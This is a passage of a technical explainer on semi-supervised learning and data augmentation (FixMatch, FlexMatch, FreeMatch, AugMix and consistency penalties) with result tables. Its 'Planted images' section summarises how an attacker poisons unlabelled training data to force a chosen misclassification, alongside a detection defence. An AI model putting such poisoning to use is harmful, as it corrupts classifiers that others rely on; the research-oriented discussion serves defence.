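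The kind of distortion also matters. On one set of 250 labels, the error was 4.84% with both CTAugment and Cutout, and 6.15% with either one alone. A small worst-case perturbation worked much worse than a large random distortion, at least for learning from few labels. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the strong augmentation with the adversarial perturbation from virtual adversarial training, the error on ordinary test images, averaged over five sets of 250 labels, was 32.26%, against 5.07% for standard FixMatch.

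### Results on CIFAR-10

Sohn and colleagues ran all the methods below with the same code and the same small Wide ResNet. ReMixMatch is a more complicated method that also uses predictions on weakly augmented images as training targets for strongly augmented ones.

| Method | Error, 40 labels | Error, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, with RandAugment | 64.01% | 39.12% |
| Π-model | not run | 54.26% |
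| Mean Teacher | not run | 32.32% |
| UDA | 29.05% | 8.82% |
| ReMixMatch | 19.10% | 5.44% |
| FixMatch with RandAugment | 13.81% | 5.07% |
| FixMatch with CTAugment | 11.39% | 5.07% |

With 250 labels, the Π-model did worse than training on the labeled examples alone with strong augmentation, so its consistency penalty did not make up for its mild distortions.

At 40 labels, FixMatch's error depends heavily on chance, which the averages don't show. On a single set of 40 labelled images, five runs differing only in random seed had errors from 5.46% to 13.32%. The choice of images matters even more. With one labelled image per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when the ten images were the most typical of their classes, and 10% when they were outliers. Sohn and colleagues needed all the CIFAR-10 labels to rank the images by typicality, so a user with only ten labels could not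 choose images this way.

### Confident mistakes

The threshold trades the number of pseudolabels against their accuracy. Sohn and colleagues measured both at the end of training, on one set of 250 labels:

| Threshold τ | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.40% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
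| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

FixMatch concludes that the accuracy of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The table supports this for low confidence thresholds, but the results for thresholds between 0.75 and 0.99 differ too little to rank those thresholds using one set of labels.

Even with a threshold of 0.95, the model ends training with more than 95% confidence in a wrong class for about 3.4% of the images, which would be some 1,700 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. These errors are hard to undo. Once a dog passes the threshold as a cat, every further step trains the model to classify distorted versions of it as a cat. This also raises the model's confidence on the weak view, which keeps the image above the threshold. Only training on similar images with correct labels can reverse the mistake. Tarvainen and Valpola described this confirmation bias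 in Mean Teacher, and a hard label makes it worse because it discards the model's remaining uncertainty.

A fixed threshold also favours classes that the model learns early. Their images pass the threshold first and improve the model on those classes, while harder classes contribute few pseudolabels or none. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that FixMatch had reached only 56.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200,000 of about a million training steps, because the model still performed badly on half of the classes.

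### Thresholds that adapt

FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabelled images that the model assigns to each class with more than 95% confidence, and divides each count by the largest one to get a ratio β between 0 and 1. The threshold for the class is then

0.95 · β / (2 − β)

Suppose 4,000 images pass the 0.95 threshold as ships, the most of any class, 2,000 as dogs and 500 as cats. FlexMatch divides each count by the largest, which gives ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.125 and thresholds of 0.95, 0.32 and 0.06. With ten classes the top probability is never below 0.1, so every image whose most likely class is "cat" gets that label, however unsure the model is. Early in training, when most images have not yet passed 0.95, FlexMatch instead divides by the number that have not passed. All thresholds therefore start near zero, which keeps a class that gets ahead by chance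 from dominating.

This accepts many more wrong labels in exchange for attention to neglected classes, the opposite of what the threshold table recommends. On balanced datasets it usually paid off, most of all with few labels:

| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
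| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

Zhang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which raises the reported accuracy of both methods and partly explains why FixMatch scores higher here than in its original tests. After 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10, FlexMatch had already reached 94.29% accuracy.

SVHN is the exception, probably because its classes differ in size. A less common digit can never match the count of the most common one, so its threshold stays low even after the model has learned it, and the method keeps accepting wrong labels.

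*FreeMatch* (2022) also replaces the fixed 0.95. It uses a running average of the model's top probability on unlabelled images as the overall threshold. For each class, it multiplies this threshold by the class's average predicted probability divided by the highest such average. For example, if the overall threshold is 0.80 and the average probability is 0.16 for ships, the highest of any class, and 0.08 for cats, then the threshold is 0.80 for ships and 0.40 for cats. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that low thresholds early in training put more unlabelled data to use, and higher ones later suppress wrong pseudolabels. FreeMatch also adds a loss term that encourages varied predictions, to keep the model from predicting only a few classes. But a rare class also has a low average probability, so the formula, like FlexMatch's,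 can lower the threshold for a class that the model already classifies well.

Distribution alignment, which Sohn and colleagues borrowed from ReMixMatch, corrects the predictions without changing the threshold. It rescales each prediction on a weak view so that the overall mix of predicted classes matches the mix among the labelled images. With 400 CIFAR-100 labels, it reduced FixMatch's error from 49.95% to 40.14%. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, FixMatch did not train well without it.

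### Planted images

An attacker can also cause confident mistakes deliberately. Users of semi-supervised learning often collect unlabelled images from the internet without inspecting them, since inspecting each one would take about as much work as labelling it. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker who controls a tiny share of these images can choose how the trained model classifies a particular picture.

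The attack exploits label propagation. The attacker adds the target picture to the unlabelled data, along with a series of images that change gradually from a labelled example of the desired wrong class into the target. Training spreads the label from each image to the next until it reaches the target. Unlike an adversarial example, the target picture needs no alteration. Accuracy on other test images stays the same.

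On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, attacks that planted 0.1% of the unlabelled data, about 50 images, succeeded against FixMatch in seven of eight attempts. At 0.2%, all eight succeeded. Across three datasets and three methods (FixMatch, UDA and the older MixMatch), the success rate was 67% at 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. Carlini cites an attack on ordinary supervised learning that needed to modify 1% of the training set. Eight attempts per setting give only rough rates, but attacks clearly succeeded more often when more of the data was planted.

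More accurate methods were easier to poison. The attack rarely worked on older methods such as the Π-model and Mean Teacher. When Carlini weakened the three newer methods by using a smaller model and shorter training, they also became harder to poison. He suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker puts there. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced successful attacks on UDA from five in eight to two in eight, but attacks on FixMatch still succeeded seven times in eight.

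An attacker who knew none of the training examples had to plant more images, and succeeded about half the time when the planted images made up 1% of the data. *The Perils of Learning from Unlabeled Data* describes a backdoor attack, in which a chosen pattern triggers the error. The attacker does not need to know how the victim trains the model.

Carlini's main defence records the model's prediction on every unlabelled image after each pass through the data, and checks how closely the changes on one image follow the previous changes on others. This works because planted images mostly influence one another, whereas the prediction on an ordinary image depends on many other images. The defence removes images that follow a few others too closely, and the user then trains the model again. It separated planted from ordinary images perfectly in every task Carlini tried, except that when an attack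 had failed anyway, it found every planted image but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

The defence doubles the training time. The ordinary images it came closest to rejecting were near-duplicates of each other, so losing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the defence.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

FixMatch trained models from random weights, but most image classifiers now start from a model pretrained on millions of images. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlabelled data still helps in that case. The researchers started from two pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, and chose six datasets on which the pretrained features alone do poorly, with two amounts of labelled data for each. The tasks include recognizing textures, grading eye disease,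 counting objects and judging distance in driving scenes. To avoid tuning on hidden labels, they chose each method's settings using measures that need only unlabelled images.

When they updated all the weights, training on the labeled data alone matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. They then used LoRA and AdaptFormer, which freeze most of the pretrained model and train small added parts, and this improved both label-only and semi-supervised training. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 12 settings. SoftMatch, a relative of FixMatch, gives uncertain pseudolabels less weight instead of discarding them.

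| Starting model and technique | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | Ensemble self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone in all four rows. SoftMatch did better than labels alone with CLIP but worse with DINOv2. These are averages, and the results varied widely between tasks. With DINOv2 and LoRA, FixMatch lowered accuracy on aerial and satellite images from 48.6% to 36.6% with one label per class, but raised it from 63.1% to 66.7% with two. On the driving scenes with ten labels per class, it lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 42.9%.

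These results are less favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, who found that UDA usually helped pretrained models. The two studies differ in their tasks, pretrained models and tuning, and neither isolates the cause of the different results.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudolabels damage what the model learned in pretraining. In a follow-up on three datasets where SoftMatch had done badly, they first trained DINOv2 on the labels and then continued with SoftMatch. Accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points on all three, so a better starting point did not prevent the harm. *Erasing the Bias* (2024) identifies another source of error in pretrained models, which favour some classes because their pretraining data was unbalanced. Its method, FineSSL, also scored lower on average than training on the labels alone in all four configurations that Zhang, Mai and colleagues tested.

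Their own method, shown in the last column of the table, keeps a model from learning from its own changing guesses. They train four models on the labels, one for each pairing of pretrained model and technique, and each votes on the class of every unlabelled image. A fresh copy of a pretrained model then learns from the averaged votes, with no threshold. Because the votes stay fixed, a mistake cannot grow more confident during training. When a single model supplied the pseudolabels, the same procedure gained at most about one point over training on the labels alone and sometimes lost accuracy, so most of the benefit comes from combining models that make different mistakes. Research on wrong pseudolabels continues, for example in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026).

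## AugMix: consistency against image corruptions

UDA and FixMatch use a consistency penalty to make up for missing labels. AugMix (Hendrycks et al., ICLR 2020) uses one on fully labeled training images, to keep the classifier accurate on types of image corruption absent from training. It generates varied but still recognizable views of an image and penalizes disagreement between three predictions.

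Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks trained directly on distortions such as blur and noise memorized them and did no better on others. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C and used it to test an older consistency method, Zheng and colleagues' stability training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with three noise strengths and three weights on the penalty. All nine models had a higher mCE than the original network. Training for agreement between an image and a noisy copy was therefore not enough, at least in a short fine-tuning of five passes through the data. AugMix uses much more varied views of each image.

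### How AugMix makes a view

AugMix starts from an image x that has already gone through the usual random crop and flip. It then does the following:

1. Draw three operations at random from a list of nine, each with a random strength. Apply only the first, the first two in sequence, or all three, with equal probability. This sequence is a chain, and its output is one altered copy of x.
2. Build two more chains in the same way, each starting again from x.
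3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the three copies pixel by pixel with these weights.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the average with x.

If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains and w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights, the finished view is

m · x + (1 − m) · ( w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x) )

AugMix draws the three weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to 1, and draws m from a Beta distribution, which generates numbers between 0 and 1. At the default settings, all sets of weights are equally likely, and so are all values of m. On average, the original image then makes up half of a view and each altered copy makes up a sixth.

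Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4. The view is 40% original, 30% first copy, 18% second copy and 12% third copy. A pixel with a value of 200 in the original and 200, 60 and 120 in the copies becomes 165 in the view.

Hendrycks and colleagues use five operations that move pixels: horizontal and vertical shifts, horizontal and vertical shears, and rotation. The other four change pixel values. Posterizing reduces the number of brightness levels, solarizing inverts the bright pixels, equalizing spreads the brightness values evenly over the available range, and autocontrast stretches them to fill it.

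### Why mix the copies

A network can memorize a small set of distortions, so the views need to vary a lot. The easiest way to get variety is to apply many operations in a row, but the damage accumulates until the image no longer resembles a photograph of anything. For example, a rotation followed by a shear and a shift can push part of the object out of the frame, and no later operation can bring it back.

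AugMix also uses many operations, six per view on average, but never applies more than three to the same copy. A badly damaged copy affects the view only in proportion to its weight, and the blend with x usually keeps the outline of the object visible. The variety comes from combining operations, since a single chain can take 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 forms if operations can repeat, before counting the different strengths. Each view then combines three chains with new weights.

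Mixing makes a view likely to keep its label but does not guarantee it. In one view out of ten, m is below 0.1 and the original is almost absent, so the choice of operations still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a colour-swapping operation that makes one kind of bird in a photograph look like another.

### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

The operations come from AutoAugment, but Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, and added no noise or blur. The model must not see ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions in training, and these include brightness and contrast changes. A model trained on darkened images could score well on darkened test images without being more robust to frost or fog. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed the overlapping operations from the AutoAugment baseline.

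This keeps the named operations separate, but some of the visual effects still overlap. Autocontrast and equalizing both change an image's contrast, and an average of several shifted copies looks a little like motion blur. On ImageNet-C, AugMix improved most on these same two corruptions, reducing error relative to AlexNet's from 79% to 58% on contrast and from 84% to 66% on motion blur. That could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the test corruptions were entirely new to the model.

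Users can also lose the separation by accident. Torchvision, a widely used computer vision library, includes the AugMix image pipeline without the consistency penalty, and by default it restores the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations. A model trained with those defaults has already been trained on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

### The three-way penalty

For each training image x with true class y, AugMix makes two views, v₁ and v₂, and minimizes

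−ln f_y(x) + λ · JS( f(x), f(v₁), f(v₂) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on x alone, so the two mixed views never enter the classification loss. They affect training only through the penalty. To compute the penalty, average the three predictions to get M, then take the mean of the three KL divergences from M:

JS = ⅓ KL( f(x) ‖ M ) + ⅓ KL( f(v₁) ‖ M ) + ⅓ KL( f(v₂) ‖ M )

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and x shows a cat. The model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on x, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on the first mixed view and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) on the second. The mean M is (0.700, 0.167, 0.133).

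| Prediction on | Probabilities | KL divergence from M |
|---|---|---|
| x | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.027 |
| v₁ | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.055 |
| v₂ | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.030 |
| Average (JS) | | 0.037 |

*How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2021), which reuses the AugMix loss, reports that AugMix sets λ to 12. With this λ, the penalty is about 0.45, twice the cross-entropy of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, even though all three predictions clearly rank "cat" first.

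The total loss is 0.67. If the model predicted M on all three inputs, the penalty would vanish and the loss would fall to 0.36. If the predictions on the mixed views instead moved to the clean prediction, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the penalty would also vanish and the loss would fall to 0.22. The second loss is lower because the clean prediction gives the labelled class a higher probability than M does.

In AugMix, the gradient flows through all three predictions, whereas UDA and FixMatch treat the prediction on the less distorted view as a fixed target. In the example, the cross-entropy pushes the model's raw score for "cat" on x up with a gradient of 0.20, while the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of 0.34. The penalty also pushes the "cat" score up by 0.50 on the first mixed view and by 0.08 on the second. One set of weights produces all three predictions, so the actual update combines these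 effects. The model becomes more confident on the mixed views, but the penalty also raises the loss when the model is more confident on x than it can be on altered versions of x.

JS also equals the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the predictions, a formula that *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) states for any number of predictions and any weights. In the example, this gives 0.817 − 0.780 = 0.037. The penalty is zero when the three predictions are identical, however uncertain they are, so it does not reward confidence on its own.

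If you pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it, JS is also the average amount of information the class gives about which prediction you picked. Since there are three equally likely predictions, this can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. The bound also follows from the formula for M. Each prediction makes up a third of M, so none of its probabilities can be more than three times the corresponding probability in M, and no KL divergence from M can exceed ln 3. The penalty reaches this limit when the model is certain of a different class on each input.

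Hendrycks and colleagues give a different upper bound, the logarithm of the number of classes, which is correct but loose for more than three classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is 6.9, while the true limit is still 1.10. With λ at 12, the penalty on one image can't exceed about 13.2. KL divergence has no such limit, so a single view that no longer matched its label could dominate a training step.

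Hendrycks and colleagues also found that comparing x with only one mixed view worked less well, and that adding a third mixed view helped little. The penalty requires predictions on three images, while ordinary training requires one. Umakantha and colleagues had to cut their batches from 512 images to 200 so that training with the penalty would fit into memory.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four network architectures on CIFAR-10 with each of several methods, and used the same AugMix settings throughout. Each number in the table is an average over the four architectures. "Standard" means crops and flips only. Mixup trains on blends of two different images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another.

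| Method | Error, clean images | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 5.0% | 26.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
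| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

AugMix reduced the error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 12.5%, with reductions of 15.7 to 18.0 points for every architecture. It also improved accuracy on all 15 corruption types at every severity level. On CIFAR-100-C, with the same settings, the average error fell from 55.6% to 38.3%.

Better accuracy on clean images cannot explain the gain, because all the methods except adversarial training have clean errors within half a point of each other. Cutout and CutMix slightly reduced the clean error but increased the error on corrupted images. In the component tests of AugMix, which separate the effect of the penalty from that of the views, most of the gain came from the views.

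### Results on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to compare AugMix on ImageNet with methods designed for larger images. Patch Uniform fills a random patch of each image with noise. MaxBlur pooling changes the network itself, smoothing the signal where the network reduces its resolution. Stylized ImageNet adds training images repainted in the style of other pictures. The table also gives the flip rate, which measures how unstable a model's predictions are.

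| Method | Clean error | mCE, ImageNet-C | Mean flip rate, ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6% | 57.2% |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3% | 45.3% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 22.8% | 72.7% | 51.7% |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 73.4% | 51.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% | 37.4% |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9% | 38.9% |

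AugMix had the lowest clean error and, among methods used alone, the lowest mCE. Part of its advantage over standard training could come from a longer run. Hendrycks and colleagues report training AugMix and AutoAugment for 180 passes through the data, and don't mention extending training for the other methods. AutoAugment is therefore the fairer comparison, and AugMix's mCE is still 4.3 points lower.

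Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's error on each corruption, so the mCE can be converted back into an error rate. The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 64% of the corrupted images, and the AugMix model still misclassifies about 54%. Corruption raises the standard model's error by 40 percentage points over its error on clean images, and AugMix's by about 32 points.

The size of the gain also varies between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported an mCE of 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean error of 23.9%, almost four points better than the baseline in the AugMix paper. *PixMix* (2021), which introduced a later augmentation method, reports an mCE of 78.2% for the baseline and 71.0% for AugMix, a gain of 7 points instead of the 12 in the AugMix paper. The AugMix model that Hendrycks and colleagues released does better than the one in their paper, with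 an mCE of 65.3% according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. All of these comparisons favour AugMix, but differences of two or three points between methods from separate papers mean little.

### The flip rate

An accurate model can still change its prediction when an image barely changes. If a camera pans slowly across a dog, the prediction should not jump from "dog" to "wolf" and back. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure this instability. It turns each test photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames in which one property, such as brightness, viewing angle or position, changes slightly from frame to frame. It covers ten kinds of change.

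The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs for which the model's top class differs. Frames in sequences with added noise have no natural order, so the metric compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate for that kind of change, and the average over the ten kinds is the mean flip rate.

In the sequences where the photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame, AlexNet's prediction changes at 11.0% of the steps. The standard ResNet-50 has a flip rate of 43% relative to AlexNet's, so its prediction changes at about 4.7% of the steps. AugMix lowers the flip rate to 25%, or about 2.8% of the steps. Over 30 steps, the average number of changes per photograph falls from 1.4 to 0.8.

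AugMix reduced the mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but AugMix still trains on shifts and rotations, which are also in ImageNet-P. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the result, because the flip rate fell by an average of 19 points on the four geometric changes (shifting, rotation, tilt and scale) and 20 points on the other six.

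Like the consistency penalty, the flip rate does not depend on whether predictions are correct, and it is zero for a model that gives every image the same class. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had a mild form of this problem. Their predictions changed between 2.2% of neighbouring frames, compared with 4.3% for standard training, but their clean error was more than three times as high. AugMix had a flip rate of 1.6% with no real loss of accuracy on clean images.

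### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence. Users can rely on a calibrated model's confidence to judge when a damaged image makes its answer unreliable, which they can't do if the model is overconfident.

To measure calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the test predictions by confidence and divide them into groups of 100. For each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared difference. For example, suppose there are two groups. In one, the model is 90% confident on average but gets 70 of 100 images right, and in the other, its average confidence matches its accuracy. The differences are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error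 is √(0.04 / 2), or about 14%. This is higher than the plain average of 10% because squaring gives more weight to large differences.

Standard training produced a calibration error of 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 23.0% on corrupted ones. The networks made many more mistakes on corrupted images, but their confidence did not fall to match. AugMix reduced the calibration errors to 3.6% and 8.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues report that on ImageNet-C, the calibration error of AugMix and of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, stays "remarkably steady" as the corruption becomes more severe and the classification error rises.

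A lower error rate leaves less room for overconfidence, but calibration can also improve with little gain in accuracy. Adversarial training roughly halved the calibration error on corrupted images, from 23.0% to 11.9%, while barely reducing the number of mistakes. In AugMix, the penalty may improve calibration directly, because it discourages confidence on an image when the model is unsure about altered versions of it. The calibration results cover only the complete method, so they can't confirm this.

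A well-calibrated model can still be useless. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes and reports 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is therefore informative only alongside the error rate. AugMix had both the best calibration and the lowest error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### No test under attack

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test their AugMix models under adversarial attack. They compare AugMix with adversarial training only on clean and corrupted images, and report no accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained models either.

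In the closest experiment to such a test, the AugMix paper added artificial wave patterns to every CIFAR-10 test image, one pattern at a time. It recorded the error for each of 1,024 patterns, ranging from broad waves to fine ones. The standard network's error exceeded 80% on some fine patterns, and AugMix did much better on medium and fine ones. However, each pattern was the same for every image and, unlike a PGD perturbation, was not fitted to the model.

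AugMix's training views have the same limitation, because the pipeline draws its operations and mixing weights independently of the model. The same three-way loss can also take attacked images, which come from a search for the model's mistakes, but the results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and calibration don't measure how well the loss works on them.

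## Where AugMix's gains come from

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It trains on varied, mixed views of each image and also penalizes disagreement between the model's predictions on them. The overall score does not show how much each change contributed, or whether the model became robust in general or only to corruptions that resemble the views.

### The penalty's share

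Hendrycks and colleagues retrained one of their four networks, a Wide ResNet, with some of the components left out:

| Training | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Error, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain of operations per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with the JS penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed views, no penalty | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed views, with the JS penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

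If you add random chains first, then mixing, then the penalty, they account for 9.9, 3.9 and 1.9 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C (63%, 25% and 12%). On CIFAR-100-C, they account for 9.7, 3.8 and 3.9 of the 17.4 points gained (56%, 22% and 22%). If you add the penalty before mixing, it contributes 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.8 on CIFAR-100-C. In either order, chains and mixing, which create the augmented views, together account for more than three quarters of the gain.

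The penalty's contribution is small but probably not due to chance. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained the same kind of network ten times with AugMix, for an average error of 11.1%, and ten times without it, for an average of 27.0%. Both averages are close to the original results, and the AugMix runs varied by about 0.2 points.

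A bigger problem is that the penalty also adds computation. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, timed NoisyMix, a later method with the same three-image penalty. One pass through CIFAR-100 took 38 seconds instead of 18, and one pass through Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, took 89 seconds instead of 33. The AugMix ablation has no run that uses this extra time to train on more views without a penalty. Some of the 1.9 points could therefore come from training on more images.

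### Why a penalty can need fewer examples

Plain augmented training gives each augmented copy of a labelled example the original's label and adds it to the training set. Consistency training applies the labels only to the originals and penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on an original and its copy. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the two methods on the same augmented copies. Their main result is for linear regression.

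Suppose each example has two features, a and b, and only a affects the value the model should predict. The augmentation doubles b. A linear model predicts u·a + v·b on the original and u·a + 2v·b on the augmented copy, so its predictions differ by v·b. A heavily weighted penalty on this difference forces v to zero without using any labels, so only u has to be learned from the labels.

Plain augmented training has to learn from the labels that b is irrelevant. Write r for y − u·a, the part of y that a leaves unexplained. The squared errors on the original and the copy are

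(r − v·b)² + (r − 2v·b)²

and summing over the examples and minimizing gives v = 0.6 · Σrb / Σb². Without the copies, the result would be Σrb / Σb². In a finite sample, r and b correlate a little by chance, so v isn't zero and the model fits some of the noise. The copies reduce this mistake by 40%, while the penalty removes it.

How much the penalty helps depends on the augmentation. If the augmentation flips the sign of b instead of doubling it, the two squared errors add up to 2r² + 2v²b², which is smallest at v = 0. Training on augmented data without the penalty then works just as well.

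For the general case, take N examples with d features and noise of variance σ² in the labels. The augmentation perturbs d_aug directions in the space of features, none of which affects the true value. A strict penalty rules out any model that uses those directions, which leaves d − d_aug to fit. Least squares projects the labels onto the set of predictions the model can make. The noise spreads evenly over N directions, and a fit with k free directions absorbs k of them, which adds an average squared error of kσ²/N per example. The excess error, measured against the true values on originals and copies, is therefore

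with the penalty: (d − d_aug) · σ²/N

with plain augmented training: (d − d_aug + d′) · σ²/N

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and measures how much noise still gets in through the perturbed directions. In the example above, if a and b are uncorrelated in the sample, d′ is 0.9 when the augmentation doubles b and 0 when it flips the sign.

With 30 features, 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and an augmentation that perturbs 25 irrelevant directions, training with the consistency penalty gives an excess error of 0.1. Plain augmented training gives between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the augmentation. Simulations by Yang and colleagues matched the formulas.

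They extend the analysis to networks with one hidden layer, where the penalty again removes the perturbed directions, but here they compare upper bounds on the error rather than the errors themselves. For classification, they build on Wei and colleagues' expansion condition. If the model's predictions stay consistent by a wide enough margin on many unlabelled inputs, the number of labels it needs depends mainly on the number of classes and much less on the size of the network.

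### Augmentations that change the label

Now suppose b does matter and the true value is a + b. Doubling b changes the true value to a + 2b, but plain augmented training still labels the copy a + b. If a and b are uncorrelated, the best fit is v = 0.6 instead of the correct 1, and more data won't correct this.

A penalty of weight λ on the squared difference also pulls v in the wrong direction, from 1 to 1/(1 + λ). But since the labels are used only with the original inputs, a smaller λ moves v back towards 1, reaching 0.91 when λ is 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, with the best λ, the excess error of consistency training goes to zero as the data grows, while plain augmented training keeps a fixed bias.

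The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the penalty has an adjustable weight. Plain augmented training could also weight the augmented copies less than the originals, which would reduce the bias in the same way. With unlimited data, the best policy in either case is to stop using the bad augmentation.

AugMix follows the safer design. A mixed view that no longer shows the labelled object can mislead the model only through the penalty.

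### The same comparison on images

Yang and colleagues then trained a Wide ResNet on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, 100 per class, with seven RandAugment copies of each. Both methods used the same copies and the same training settings, so the comparison controls for the extra images that complicate the AugMix ablation. The penalty was the distance between the predictions on original and copy. Accuracy on ordinary test images, averaged over five runs, was:

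| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain augmented training | 69.40% |
| Originals only (λ = 0) | 62.82% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 68.63% |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 70.56% |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 70.52% |
| Penalty, λ = 20 | 68.65% |

The penalty adds 1.2 points at its best weight, but training with a badly chosen weight does worse than plain augmented training. Most of the improvement over training on the original inputs again comes from the augmentation.

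The penalty's advantage was larger when copies were scarce, as the theory predicts. With λ at 10, it was 2.1 points with one copy per image and 1.0 with fifteen. The advantage also shrank as the augmentation got stronger. The penalty led by 2.1 points with one random operation per copy, tied with five in a row, and trailed by 0.7 points with ten. Yang and colleagues believe this is because heavy distortion changes what the image shows, so the penalty enforces agreement between images that should get different predictions. According to their theory, λ should be lower in that case, but they kept it at 10, so the experiment doesn't test how well a properly tuned penalty tolerates bad augmentations.

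The penalty also helped FixMatch when Yang and colleagues added it for the labelled images. With 10,000 labelled images, accuracy rose from 67.74% to 71.24% when there were 5,000 unlabelled images and from 70.76% to 74.04% when there were 20,000.

A consistency penalty can thus add one or two points of accuracy without any extra images. It added about as much to AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, although that experiment measured accuracy on corrupted images rather than ordinary ones.

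### Vision transformers gain more than convolutional networks

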